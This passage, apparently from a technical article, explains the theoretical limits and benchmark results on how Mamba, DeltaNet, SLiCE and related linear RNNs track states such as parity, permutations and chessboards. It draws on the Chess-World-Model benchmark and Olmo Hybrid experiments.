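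It is unclear whether Mamba works in the same way. A transformer can fetch the vector from exactly eight tokens back, whereas Mamba would need gates that store the right vector and keep it intact for eight tokens. Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer in Merrill and colleagues' experiments, so it learns some efficient method, but nobody appears to have run Li and colleagues' tests on a Mamba model to identify it.

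### Bounded length and added depth

All of these limits are asymptotic. They don't establish the length at which a given model fails, so they don't show that a model will fail on Othello games, which have at most 60 moves.

Every bounded task has a solution in principle. A finite set of strings is star-free, because it can be defined by listing its members and joining them with "or". The set of legal Othello games is finite, so by Sarrof and colleagues' theorem, some positive diagonal SSM gives exactly the legal moves after every sequence of moves. The theorem puts no limit on the size of that model, and one built from a list of all games would be impossibly large. Still, when a Mamba loses track of an Othello board, its errors come from its size, depth or training, not from the limit in the S5 theorem.

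Adding layers also helps. If each layer doubles the number of moves covered, six layers are enough for 60 moves and ten for 1,000. Models of ordinary depth could therefore track permutations over quite long texts if they learned this method in training.

This approach requires a compact summary of any stretch of moves. The combined effect of a thousand permutations of five objects is still one of 120 permutations. Chess moves given as a starting square and a target square also have a fairly compact summary, which records where each square's content came from. Othello has no obvious compact summary. Because captures depend on the board, the effect of ten moves is a rule that assigns a new board to each possible old one. An Othello model can't easily store such a rule, so it is more likely to rely on approximate shortcuts.

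Adding layers can remove the limit for some groups if the update rule isn't restricted to positive factors. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) describes a theorem about diagonal SSMs whose factors may be complex numbers. Such a model with k layers can track a group if and only if the group breaks down into k steps, each of which is a group where order does not matter. Tracking rearrangements of three objects takes two layers, and four objects take three. No number of layers is enough for five objects. Mamba's factors are positive, so it cannot track even the first step, which is a flip between two states, like a light switch.

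*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves, assuming a slightly strengthened version of the conjecture, that uniformly random sequences from A5, the group of even permutations of five objects, are hard as well. Any sequence can be disguised as a random one by inserting a random rearrangement after each move and merging its inverse into the next move. Each move then looks random on its own, but the insertions cancel and the final result is easy to recover. A circuit that succeeded on nearly all random sequences could therefore also solve the hardest ones.

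Real games and stories are not random sequences of permutations, and hard cases may be much rarer in them. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking a chessboard from moves written as starting and target squares is as hard as S5. But their proof uses a position with a black rook and four black queens on the back row, where exchanging two of these pieces takes 12 moves, six by each side, while White moves a piece back and forth. A game with 40 moves per player has room for only six such exchanges. The proof also depends on the notation, and they note that it may not carry over to the standard one.

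## Parity: negative eigenvalues, rotations and accumulated error

Tracking two cups that keep swapping places is the same task as parity, which Sarrof and colleagues proved Mamba cannot do at arbitrary length. A single memory cell can solve parity if the update rule can flip the cell's sign, which Mamba's update rule cannot do.

### One cell that flips

The cell starts at h = 0. An input of 0 leaves h unchanged, and an input of 1 multiplies h by −1 and adds 1, so h always equals the parity of the ones so far. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, h takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1.

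Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a cell halves its value and adds 1 whenever it reads a 1. On an input of all ones, its value goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so eventually the cell holds the same number after an odd count as after an even one, and no later layer can tell whether the count was odd or even.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this argument beyond diagonal matrices. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales some direction in the memory, and the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its multipliers. They proved that a linear RNN with a fixed number of layers and finite precision can solve parity at arbitrary length only if, in at least one layer, some input gives the transition matrix a negative or complex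 eigenvalue. Under the same limits, the standard version of DeltaNet, a linear RNN whose transition matrices mix cells but have eigenvalues between 0 and 1, also cannot solve parity at arbitrary length.

The proof needs the number of bits per cell to stay fixed. A cell with a multiplier of 1 can count the ones, and the last binary digit of the count is the parity. Counting to t takes log2(t + 1) bits, so the logarithmic precision in Merrill and colleagues' theorem would be enough. Counting to 60 takes six bits, so on short inputs the difficulty is reading the parity from the count. The layers above the memory have to learn a function that switches between 0 and 1 each time the count rises by one. Counting may be how Jiang's small Mamba models carried a decodable parity despite the theorem.

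### Accuracy with and without negative eigenvalues

Grazzi and colleagues' remedy is to replace each multiplier s with 2s − 1, which extends the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without extra computation. They trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on ones of 40 to 256. The scores below run from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, and each is the best of three training runs.

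| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Accuracy on parity rises from chance to perfect in both models. These results are from the best run, so they are good evidence that training can find the solution but weaker evidence that it usually does.

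Mamba gains much less on modular arithmetic, and a second theorem by Grazzi and colleagues suggests why. On a long run of ones, a layer with real eigenvalues ends up alternating between at most two values. That is enough to tell odd from even but not to count modulo 3, which requires complex eigenvalues. The theorem exempts powers of two because layers can work like the digits of a binary counter. To count modulo 4, the lower layer flips at every 1 and the upper layer flips only when the lower one returns to 0. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* tests Mamba with negative eigenvalues on a task that combines parity with counting modulo 4. A one-layer model failed to generalise, while a two-layer model trained on sequences of up to 60 moves stayed accurate up to 360.

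There is also causal evidence that a trained network uses the flip. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 280 million parameters to predict the text of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and print some of their values between shuffles. Only the version with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables reliably. Each of its layers has several parallel memories, or heads, and head 3 of layer 12 was the only one in the network that consistently set its eigenvalue to about −1. When they restricted the eigenvalue range of each head in that layer to [0, 1], one head at a time, accuracy dropped sharply for head 3 and did not change for any other.

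### Rotations, reflections and blocks

A complex eigenvalue corresponds to a rotation. Two memory cells can hold the coordinates of a point on a circle. If each 1 in the input turns the point by 120 degrees, the point returns to its start after three 1s, so its position gives the count of 1s modulo 3. Turning by 360/n degrees counts modulo n, and a half turn (n = 2) is the sign flip that solves parity.

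Mamba-3 (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this way. It pairs up the recurrent state's cells and multiplies each pair by a fading factor and a rotation, both computed from the current token. On sequences longer than those in training, it scored 100% on parity, 98.5% on modular arithmetic and 87.8% on modular arithmetic with brackets, again on a scale where 0 is guessing. Without the rotation, it scored 2.3%, 1.5% and 0.7%. Lahoti and colleagues describe Mamba-2 as no better than random guessing on such tasks. That matches its 0.9% score on parity but not its 47.8% on modular arithmetic without brackets.

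Mamba-3 keeps a running total of the rotation angles and applies it to whatever it writes and reads, leaving the stored cells unrotated. In the parity solution, these cells could stay the same throughout while the total angle carried all the information. A probe on the stored cells alone could therefore miss a state that the model holds, so one should apply the accumulated rotation to the cells before probing them. This follows from the published equations, but nobody appears to have tested it with a probe.

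DeltaNet uses reflections instead. Its transition matrix is I − c k kᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and c is a number, both computed from the token. The matrix scales k by 1 − c and leaves every direction perpendicular to k unchanged. *Olmo Hybrid* illustrates the effect with k = (1, −1)/√2. If two cells hold 3 and 7, then c = 1, the largest value in the standard version, replaces both with their average, 5, so the state no longer shows which cell held which value. The extended range allows c = 2, which swaps them to 7 and 3. Gated DeltaNet also applies a fading factor between 0 and 1 in this update, as Mamba does.

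One reflection per token can swap two items. A rearrangement that moves k items may need k − 1 swaps, so DeltaProduct multiplies several reflection matrices at each token, and its computation grows in proportion to their number. Two reflections also make a rotation, which lets a DeltaProduct layer count modulo any n.

Grazzi and colleagues' experiments on rearranging five objects support the swap-counting argument. When the input contained only single swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, even though swaps alone can produce all 120 arrangements. Adding rearrangements of three objects lowered accuracy substantially. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens, which gives the model four reflections, let a five-layer DeltaNet track about 50 rearrangements. Mamba did badly in every variant, with or without negative eigenvalues.

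A third option is a block-diagonal transition matrix, which splits the cells into small groups and mixes them freely within each group. SLiCE, a family of linear RNNs with structured transition matrices, includes this design. A 2×2 block can represent both rotations and reflections, so one such layer can track three cups, whose rearrangements correspond to the symmetries of a triangle. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* remarks that even 2×2 blocks would in principle let these models track five objects. This seems too strong for blocks with real entries, because 2×2 real blocks that keep a finite set of states apart can only produce the symmetries of polygons. Larger blocks or complex entries would be enough. For example, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects correspond to the rotations of an icosahedron, which a 3×3 block can represent.

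### Updates that commute

Mamba-3's rotations can represent more than sign flips can, but they still commute. Turning a point by 120 degrees and by 180 degrees gives the same result in either order. DeltaNet can use reflections, which generally do not commute, so a single layer can track swaps whose order matters.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* proves that a single diagonal layer with finite precision can track a group of moves only if their order makes no difference, even if its multipliers are complex. This holds although the input term makes the content of the memory depend on order.

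The proof first discards the cells that cannot help. If some token makes a cell shrink, grow or drift, repeating that token drives the cell to a fixed value or out of range. The remaining cells all rotate about some centre. If two tokens rotate a cell about different centres, combining them can produce a net shift. For example, a half turn about 0 sends h to −h, and a half turn about 1 sends h to 2 − h. Doing the first and then the second sends h to h + 2, and repeating the pair increases h without limit. All tokens must therefore rotate the cell about the same centre, and such rotations commute.

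A second layer can restore the order. Suppose we can rearrange three cups A, B and C with two moves. A "swap" exchanges the cups in positions 1 and 2, and a "shift" moves the last cup to the front and the others one place to the right. The lower layer holds a sign that reverses at every swap. The upper layer holds an angle, and a shift adds 120 degrees if the sign is positive and subtracts 120 degrees if it is negative.

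- Swap, then shift, gives C, B, A. The sign is negative and the angle is −120.
- Shift, then swap, gives A, C, B. The sign is negative and the angle is +120.

The sign and the angle together identify the arrangement after any number of moves. Shifting twice and then swapping also gives C, B, A, and the angle is 240 degrees, which is the same as −120.

Training from the usual random start did not reach this solution. The same paper trained one- and two-layer diagonal models, including models with complex multipliers, on sequences of up to 60 moves. With three objects, none stayed above 90% accuracy at 100 moves, while ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks did so at 1,000. When training started close to the hand-built solution, the model learned the task and generalised to sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

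### Errors that a linear update cannot remove

Even a model that has learned the right update can lose the state over a long sequence. Suppose rounding or imperfect training leaves the parity cell at 1.02 instead of 1. The next flip takes it to −0.02 and the one after that back to 1.02, so the error changes sign but never shrinks.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove a general version in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. It covers any series of moves that returns every state to where it began, such as two flips or three turns of 120 degrees. In a linear RNN, the combined update for such a series is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If this update returns two stored states exactly to where they began, it also leaves every other point on the line through them fixed. An error that moves one state towards the other leaves it on that line, so the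 update preserves the error.

New errors then add to the old ones. If two states are 1 apart, a readout that picks the nearer state fails once the error reaches 0.5. A steady drift of 0.001 per cycle reaches 0.5 after 500 cycles.

Fading the state with a multiplier of −0.99 does not solve the problem, because it shrinks the gap between odd and even by the same factor as the error. The gap falls to 37% of its original size after 100 flips and 0.7% after 500. The update of a classical recurrent network is nonlinear in its state, so it can pull 1.02 towards 1 and −0.02 towards 0, but this gives up the exact parallel computation that makes linear RNNs fast to train.

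Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 moves and tested them on sequences of 100 to 1,000. The table gives the longest length at which the best run reached at least 90% accuracy, first for one layer and then for two. The best run comes from a search over settings and three random seeds. A value of 60 means the model learned the task but did not generalise to 100 moves.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Three objects |
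|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | fail / 60 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | fail / 60 |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | fail / 100 | fail / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Classical recurrent network (tanh) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

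The one-layer Mamba with negative eigenvalues tracked three objects through 100 moves. Its architecture provably cannot solve this task at every length, so the solution it learned must work only up to some length. Gated DeltaProduct can express the task but still failed after 400 moves. Whether a model can express a task is therefore a poor predictor of how long its tracking lasts.

The exact lengths are less reliable than the overall pattern. On counting modulo 6, a one-layer AUSSM, a diagonal SSM built from pure rotations, reached 940 in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* but only 200 here. One exception among the linear updates is a network whose gates depend only on the current token, which reached 1,000 on three objects with two layers.

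Chung and colleagues also injected random noise into the memory at step 20 and compared the result with a noise-free run. The classical networks cut the disturbance by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps and then kept it small. The Mamba variants reduced it only through the general fading of their memory, and the token-gated network amplified it. In another test, they measured how far copies of the same state had spread, relative to the smallest gap between different states. Linear models typically failed when this ratio came close to 1, and the step at which it first passed 0.5 correlated strongly with the sequence length at which the model failed (r = 0.87 on logarithmic scales). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because no readout can separate states whose copies overlap.

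A cleaner test changed only the activation function of a simple one-layer recurrent network. The network failed on three objects when it had no activation function or one that only normalises the whole vector, but it reached 1,000 moves with tanh, ReLU or a maximum. This is strong evidence that correction, rather than some other feature of classical networks, accounts for the difference.

Parity is a weak test of tracking because an error that only changes sign stays harmless as long as it is small. The tasks in these experiments also never overwrite the state, because every move transforms it. A move that writes a new value, as "Nf3" does for the square f3 in chess, erases the old error along with the old content. Accumulated error should therefore matter most when the text keeps describing changes and seldom restates the resulting state.

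Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, tried to bring nonlinear updates back into large language models. Their layer tracked three objects perfectly on sequences longer than those in training. A 7-billion-parameter hybrid of these layers and attention also beat an equivalent Gated DeltaNet hybrid by 0.4 to 0.5 points of perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), with a recurrent state a third of the size. The layer must process tokens one at a time, which slows training, but replacing a single layer of an existing hybrid with it gave comparable accuracy gains.

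### What happened in language-model training

Better state tracking has helped much less with ordinary text than with these tasks. Grazzi and colleagues pre-trained DeltaNet and Mamba on web text with each eigenvalue range. The versions with negative eigenvalues had similar but slightly worse perplexity during training. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues did better on code and mathematics, where the theory predicts a benefit.

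*Olmo Hybrid* is the largest controlled test. It replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

To find out whether negative eigenvalues were responsible, the researchers tested models without them on short programs that shuffle five variables. A pure Gated DeltaNet model had been nearly perfect at every length tested, but without negative eigenvalues its accuracy fell to 21% after 64 updates, about what guessing among five values would give. A hybrid model's accuracy fell to 36% after 128 updates.

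In language modelling, removing negative eigenvalues made almost no difference. The researchers trained hybrids of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured bits per byte (lower is better) on a set of benchmarks. The largest model scored 0.667 without negative eigenvalues and 0.669 with them. The only sizeable gap was at 370 million parameters, where the model scored 0.828 without them and 0.799 with them, but the neighbouring sizes did not repeat it. *Olmo Hybrid* calls the lack of a clear overall effect a potential disagreement with theory.

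Architecture still mattered at 1 billion parameters, where a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers scored 0.698, worse than both the Gated DeltaNet hybrids and the transformer, which scored 0.682. Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues still mixes cells, and *Olmo Hybrid* leaves open whether this alone lets it do things that transformers cannot. Some other consequence of a richer update may therefore explain why the hybrid predicted text better, but the sign flip does not.

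Siems and colleagues suggest one possible reason why exact tracking helps so little with real code. A program may branch on a random number or an outside service's reply, and the text does not show which branch it took. The reader must then keep probabilities for several states and discard some when a later line rules them out. They construct sequences on which these probabilities shrink exponentially when a linear RNN stores them in the natural way.

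Nobody yet knows how much the rotations in Mamba-3 help with text. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 averages 56.4% accuracy on language benchmarks at 1.5 billion parameters, against 55.7% for Mamba-2, but Mamba-3 also changes other parts of the layer. Their language-modelling ablations remove those other changes and keep the rotations.

Accumulated error does seem to affect large models. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that its instruction-tuned versions scored much lower when compiled in the usual way for speed, and that storing the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers largely restored the scores. The team suspects that small rounding differences compound from one recurrent update to the next, which attention layers avoid. The benchmarks were general, so the drop shows sensitivity to rounding but can't be attributed specifically to losing a tracked state.

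### Which colours an Othello memory would store

These results suggest a prediction about Othello that nobody appears to have tested. If memory cells store Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" labels as +1 and −1, the update has to multiply the whole board by −1 at each token. A Mamba with negative eigenvalues can do that with a constant multiplier, and Mamba-3 can do it with a half turn. The original Mamba can do neither, and if it instead rewrote the board one layer higher at every move, it would soon run out of layers.

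Labelling discs as black or white suits Mamba much better. An uncaptured disc keeps its colour, so its cell only needs a multiplier close to 1. A captured disc always takes the colour of the player who just moved, so Mamba's gate can handle the capture well by wiping the cell and writing a known value. Working out which discs a move captures is equally hard under either labelling.

Legal moves also depend on whose turn it is. Mamba receives no position numbers, so it has to compute whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. This is parity again, but the model has to solve it only once per token instead of once per square, and there are never more than 60 moves. A higher layer could then combine colour and turn, with some channels passing the board on when black is to move and others passing it on with reversed signs when white is to move. The recurrent state would represent squares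 as black or white, and the residual stream above it would represent them as "mine" or "yours".

To test this, a researcher would train linear probes on both the recurrent state and the upper residual stream, using both sets of labels. Black/white/empty probes should be more accurate on the recurrent state and mine/yours/empty probes on the upper residual stream, while an untrained Mamba should show neither advantage. A sharper test is to train a probe only on positions with black to move, where "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, then apply it to positions with white to move and score only the occupied squares. The probe should still classify black discs as black if the state stores colours, but get nearly every disc backwards if it stores "mine" and "yours".

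Games in which a player has to pass would test whether a model relies only on the move count to track whose turn it is. A pass leaves no token in the transcript, so after one, an even count no longer means that black is to move. Such a model would then predict legal moves for the wrong player.

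## Chess-World-Model: predicting the exact board from ten million games

Negative eigenvalues make a large difference on parity and permutations but almost none on ordinary text. A real game lies somewhere between those tasks and text. Walker and Lyons built the Chess-World-Model benchmark to test richer update rules. Each model reads the moves of a game and must output the complete position after every move.

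Chess-World-Model trains models to predict the board, so it measures what an architecture can learn to track when given the correct label for every square. It doesn't show whether a model trained only to predict the next move, like HaileyStormC's chess Mamba, also learns to represent the board. A poor result would still be evidence against this, because an architecture that can't learn the board from direct labels is unlikely to learn it without them.

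### A chess move as a transition matrix

Each move consists of the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so "d3c4" moves whatever is on d3 to c4. In standard notation, the same move might be "Bxc4", which shows that the piece is a bishop and that it captures something.

Suppose a memory has one cell per square, with 0 for an empty square and a different number for each kind of piece. The move d3c4 leaves 62 cells alone and changes the other two:

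new d3 = 0

new c4 = old d3

For the pair (d3, c4), the transition matrix therefore has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). If a white bishop on d3 has the code 3 and a black pawn on c4 has the code −1, the pair (3, −1) becomes (0, 3).

The 1 that copies the bishop is off the diagonal, so a diagonal matrix can't make the copy. It can clear both cells, but the layer would then have to write the bishop into c4 from the token alone, and the token doesn't specify the piece. Changing coordinates can't make this 2×2 matrix diagonal, because applying it twice gives all zeros, and the only diagonal matrix with that property is the zero matrix.

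The matrix also splits into two simpler steps, clearing c4 and then swapping the two cells. A move to an empty square needs only the swap, which a single reflection in a Gated DeltaNet layer can do if the layer allows negative eigenvalues.

Even Mamba can easily track which squares are occupied. A move fills its target square and empties its source square whatever stood there before, so a gate can overwrite the old values. Castling and en passant are exceptions because they also change squares that the token doesn't name. Tracking the kind of piece on each square is harder. To determine what stands on c4 after a move from d3, a model needs the identity of the piece that stood on d3, which may depend on an earlier move to d3, and so on back to the starting position. A diagonal model can follow such a chain by passing the answer up through its layers, so it should have the most trouble with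 pieces that have moved many times.

### How far the hardness proof reaches

Merrill and colleagues treat chess as a state-tracking problem in this notation. The input is a position and a list of moves, and the output is the resulting position, or a null result if any move is illegal. The matrices above suggest why this is as hard as composing permutations of five objects. No single move swaps two pieces, but if pieces stand on squares a and b and square c is empty, the moves a to c, b to a and c to b swap them, and the product of the three matrices represents that swap.

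The board has only 64 squares, so the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the game. Chess has a finite number of positions, so it is a finite automaton. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a single layer with a full, token-dependent transition matrix can simulate any finite automaton. Their general construction uses one memory cell per state, which is impractical for chess, but the copying matrices need only a few cells per square.

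*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* proves a theorem about diagonal models that doesn't depend on whether TC0 and NC1 differ. Together with the chess encoding, this theorem implies that even Mamba-3, with any fixed number of layers, cannot track chess games of unlimited length.

Real games stop long before that matters. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The exchanges in the hardness proof contain neither, and each takes 12 moves counting both sides, so only eight fit before a player can claim one. Merrill and colleagues leave draws out of the problem, noting only that the repeated positions in these sequences would technically lead to a draw. Captures and pawn moves eventually run out, so a game that ends at the first claimable draw has bounded length. As with Othello, the theorems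 therefore don't rule out a perfect Mamba model for such games, but it might have to be very large.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by combining neighbouring stretches of actions. If each layer combined stretches in pairs, a game of 70 moves would need seven layers and one of 330 would need nine, while the largest models in the benchmark have six. One layer might combine more than two stretches, so six layers could still be enough, but the comparison suggests that long games should be harder for models that rely on such shortcuts.

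### Seventy-five labels per position

Walker and Lyons took 10 million games from Lichess's March 2025 records and dropped any with fewer than ten moves per player. Each move is a single token. The vocabulary allows 20,480 combinations of source, target and promotion piece, of which only 1,968 occur.

After every move, the model predicts 75 labels. The first 64 give the contents of each square, with 13 options: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. These outputs have the same form as the linear probes Karvonen fitted to Chess-GPT, but here training also adjusts the network underneath. The other 11 labels cover the player to move, the four castling rights, any possible en passant capture, and two counters with two labels each. The counters are the move number and the halfmove clock, which counts moves since the last capture or pawn move and is used for the fifty-move rule.

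The extra labels require different kinds of update. Castling rights can only be lost, and any move from or to the starting square of a king or rook removes the rights that depend on that piece, so the move token alone is enough to update them. The player to move alternates with each move, so the model only needs to track parity. The move number requires a growing count. The halfmove clock is the most demanding because it resets on captures, which the token doesn't mark, so the model has to track whether the target square was occupied.

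The main score, exact-state accuracy, is the share of positions with all 75 labels correct:

ExactState(t) = 1 if every label at step t is correct, otherwise 0

Exact-board accuracy is much stricter than per-label accuracy. If a model got 99.9% of labels right, with errors spread at random, only about 93% of its positions would be entirely correct.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent models: Mamba-3, SLiCE with block-diagonal transitions, and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. They trained each at four sizes, from one layer and about 3 million parameters to six layers and about 38 million. They tried 108 combinations of training settings for every model at every size, then retrained the best ones for four passes through the data. This makes the comparison much fairer than HaileyStormC's, in which only Mamba had its shape tuned.

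### Human games and random legal play

The first test set has 10,000 human games from April 2025, the month after the training games. The second has 10,000 games in which both sides choose uniformly at random among their legal moves until the game ends or a player could claim a draw. The third has random games cut to the lengths of human games.

Random play tests whether a model has learned the rules, because in human games it can rely on players' habits instead. The move g1f3 doesn't name a piece, but in human games it is nearly always a knight leaving its starting square. The move e1g1 is usually White castling, which also moves the rook. In random games, the king has often left e1, so e1g1 may be an ordinary rook move. A model that has learned only each token's usual meaning will then misplace pieces, unlike one that tracks the board.

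The training data and the random test games use the same 1,968 move tokens, so only the positions and the order of the moves are new in the random games. Walker and Lyons also measured how soon a test game stops matching any training game. Based on their counts, this happens at about 11 moves in a human game and three in a random one, counting each player's moves separately.

Memorised openings don't explain the results on human games. About 17% of the positions in the human test set followed a move sequence that also occurred in training, and 23% matched a training position in everything but the counters. When Walker and Lyons left out either group, the largest models still got 99.93% to 99.98% of positions exactly right. The models may still rely on patterns common to human games, and the tests on random games check for this.

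The third test set exists because random games are long. Neither side is trying to win, so these games average about 329 positions, compared with 70 for human games. Each piece moves about ten times on average in a random game and about twice in a human one. A drop in accuracy on the full random games could therefore come from either the strange positions or the length.

### Accuracy by model size

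The table gives exact-state accuracy in per cent, first on human games and then on random games of human length.

| Model | 1 layer, ~3M parameters | 2 layers, ~8M | 4 layers, ~18M | 6 layers, ~38M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.82 / 12.38 | 74.44 / 39.10 | 99.86 / 92.51 | 99.96 / 97.38 |
| SLiCE | 41.20 / 19.44 | 96.57 / 74.65 | 99.85 / 94.40 | 99.95 / 96.60 |
| Mamba-3 | 51.96 / 26.47 | 98.13 / 81.62 | 99.94 / 97.52 | 99.99 / 99.03 |
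| Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 / 23.68 | 99.12 / 88.43 | 99.93 / 98.06 | 99.96 / 98.71 |

With two layers, the recurrent models score far higher than the transformer on both test sets, and Gated DeltaNet gets more than twice as many random positions right as the transformer does. With four layers, at 17 to 20 million parameters, all the models score between 99.85% and 99.94% on human games, but their scores on random games still range from 92.51% to 98.06%.

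At the largest size, the transformer nearly catches up. It beats SLiCE on random games, 97.38% to 96.60%, but stays behind the other two. The recurrent models' advantage is therefore mainly at small sizes. Width, depth and parameter count all grow together in this experiment, so it can't show which of them narrows the gap. Depth is plausibly the cause, since a transformer has no memory to update and needs several layers to work out where a piece came from.

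A model with 99% exact-state accuracy still makes errors in many games. The largest Mamba-3 predicted every position correctly in 89.4% of the random games of human length, the transformer in 76.6% and SLiCE in 73.6%. All four models did so in at least 98.97% of human games.

Mamba-3's errors come in clusters. If each of about 70 positions in a game had an independent 0.97% chance of being wrong, only half the games would be free of errors, but 89.4% are. One would expect clustering from a model that tracks a state, because a misread move leaves a piece misplaced in several positions in a row, until something corrects it.

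### What goes wrong in very long games

Every model's accuracy falls much further on the full random games. At the largest size, Mamba-3 scores 81.13%, SLiCE 73.46%, the transformer 72.93% and Gated DeltaNet 61.19%. Gated DeltaNet's drop is the most surprising, since it scored 98.71% on random games of human length.

Walker and Lyons traced the errors to particular labels and stages of the game. The table gives percentages for the largest models on the full random games, and its last three columns give exact-state accuracy at different stages.

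| Model | All 64 squares | Both counters | All 75 labels | Moves 80–100 | Moves 240–260 | Moves 400–420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.25 | 84.85 | 72.93 | 89.75 | 72.82 | 0.04 |
| SLiCE | 84.97 | 84.77 | 73.46 | 86.50 | 82.01 | 14.34 |
| Mamba-3 | 92.08 | 86.99 | 81.13 | 96.01 | 88.26 | 20.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.44 | 65.92 | 61.19 | 95.07 | 13.23 | 0.00 |

Gated DeltaNet gets the move counters wrong more often than the board. It predicts all 64 squares correctly in 87.44% of positions, second only to Mamba-3, but both counters in only 65.92%. Between moves 240 and 260, its exact-state accuracy is 13%, but it still gets 98.60% of individual labels right. That is about one wrong label per position, far fewer than a scrambled board would produce.

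The counters probably explain most of the collapse in the other models too, at least in the longest games. At moves 500 to 520, no model predicts any position exactly, but on average only two to five of the 75 labels are wrong. The move number is then above 250. Each counter label has 256 possible values, and the models can learn a value only from games in which it occurs. Human games that long are very rare, so the models had almost no chance to learn these values. Mamba had a similar weakness in Sarrof and colleagues' counting tasks.

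Board predictions are still less accurate in longer games. Even Mamba-3 misplaces at least one piece in 8% of positions from the full random games, while it predicts all 75 labels correctly in 99% of positions from random games of human length. Balogh and Jelasity found a related effect in chess transformers trained to predict moves on games of at most 150 moves. Beyond that length, many of the models suddenly became extremely unreliable, especially those that learned to predict all legal moves at once. They take this as a sign that the models have no abstract, length-independent representation of the board. In Walker and Lyons' recurrent models, the decline is mostly gradual when the counters are excluded, which fits accumulating errors better than a hard cutoff.

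### Weaker transition matrices

Each recurrent model has a simpler version, which Walker and Lyons trained in the same way. SLiCE can use diagonal transitions instead of blocks, Mamba-2 has positive diagonal factors where Mamba-3 has rotations, and Gated DeltaNet can run without negative eigenvalues. The table shows the richer version's gain in exact-state accuracy, in percentage points, on random games of human length.

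| Richer version vs simpler version | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiCE: block-diagonal vs diagonal | +9.62 | +22.18 | +7.51 | +5.34 |
| Mamba-3 vs Mamba-2 | +3.37 | +13.20 | +3.33 | +3.23 |
| Gated DeltaNet: with vs without negative eigenvalues | +1.15 | +8.05 | +2.00 | −0.15 |

The gains shrink in the larger models partly because there is less room for improvement. But Mamba-2 gets 1.7 times as many positions wrong as Mamba-3 with two layers, and 4.3 times as many with six (4.20% against 0.97%). Both models improve with scale, but the transition matrix does not become less important.

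On the full random games, the largest Mamba-2 reaches 50.02%, against 81.13% for Mamba-3. On human games the same two models score 99.88% and 99.99%, so testing only on human games would have made the update rule seem unimportant.

Mamba-2's transition matrices commute and cannot copy a piece from one square to another. Yet with six layers it reconstructs every square, castling right and counter in 95.80% of positions in random games of human length. With four layers it reaches 94.20%, compared with 92.51% for a transformer of the same size. The limits proved for diagonal models at unlimited length therefore don't prevent a Mamba of ordinary size from tracking a chessboard fairly accurately over 70 moves.

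Gated DeltaNet's negative eigenvalues help at the three smaller sizes and slightly hurt at the largest. Without them, a single layer cannot swap a piece with an empty square in one step. A six-layer network may be able to move the piece another way, such as by reading its identity in one layer and writing it to the new square in the next, but Walker and Lyons didn't test this explanation. On the full random games, the two versions score 61.19% and 61.17%, but both numbers mostly reflect the counters.

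### How much weight the comparisons can bear

The SLiCE comparison is flawed because block-diagonal matrices take more parameters. At the largest size, the block-diagonal model has 38.2 million parameters and the diagonal model has 27.2 million. Comparing across sizes answers most of this objection. The four-layer block-diagonal model scores 94.40% with 18.6 million parameters, while the larger six-layer diagonal model scores 91.26%. The diagonal model was also numerically unstable on some random games, so that may account for part of its lower score, rather than an inability to copy cells.

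The Mamba pair is closer in size, but Mamba-3 changes more than the transition matrix, and Walker and Lyons used a variant that also has several inputs and outputs per memory. They caution that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the transition matrix. The Gated DeltaNet pair is the cleanest comparison, since both versions have exactly the same number of parameters, and it has the smallest gains.

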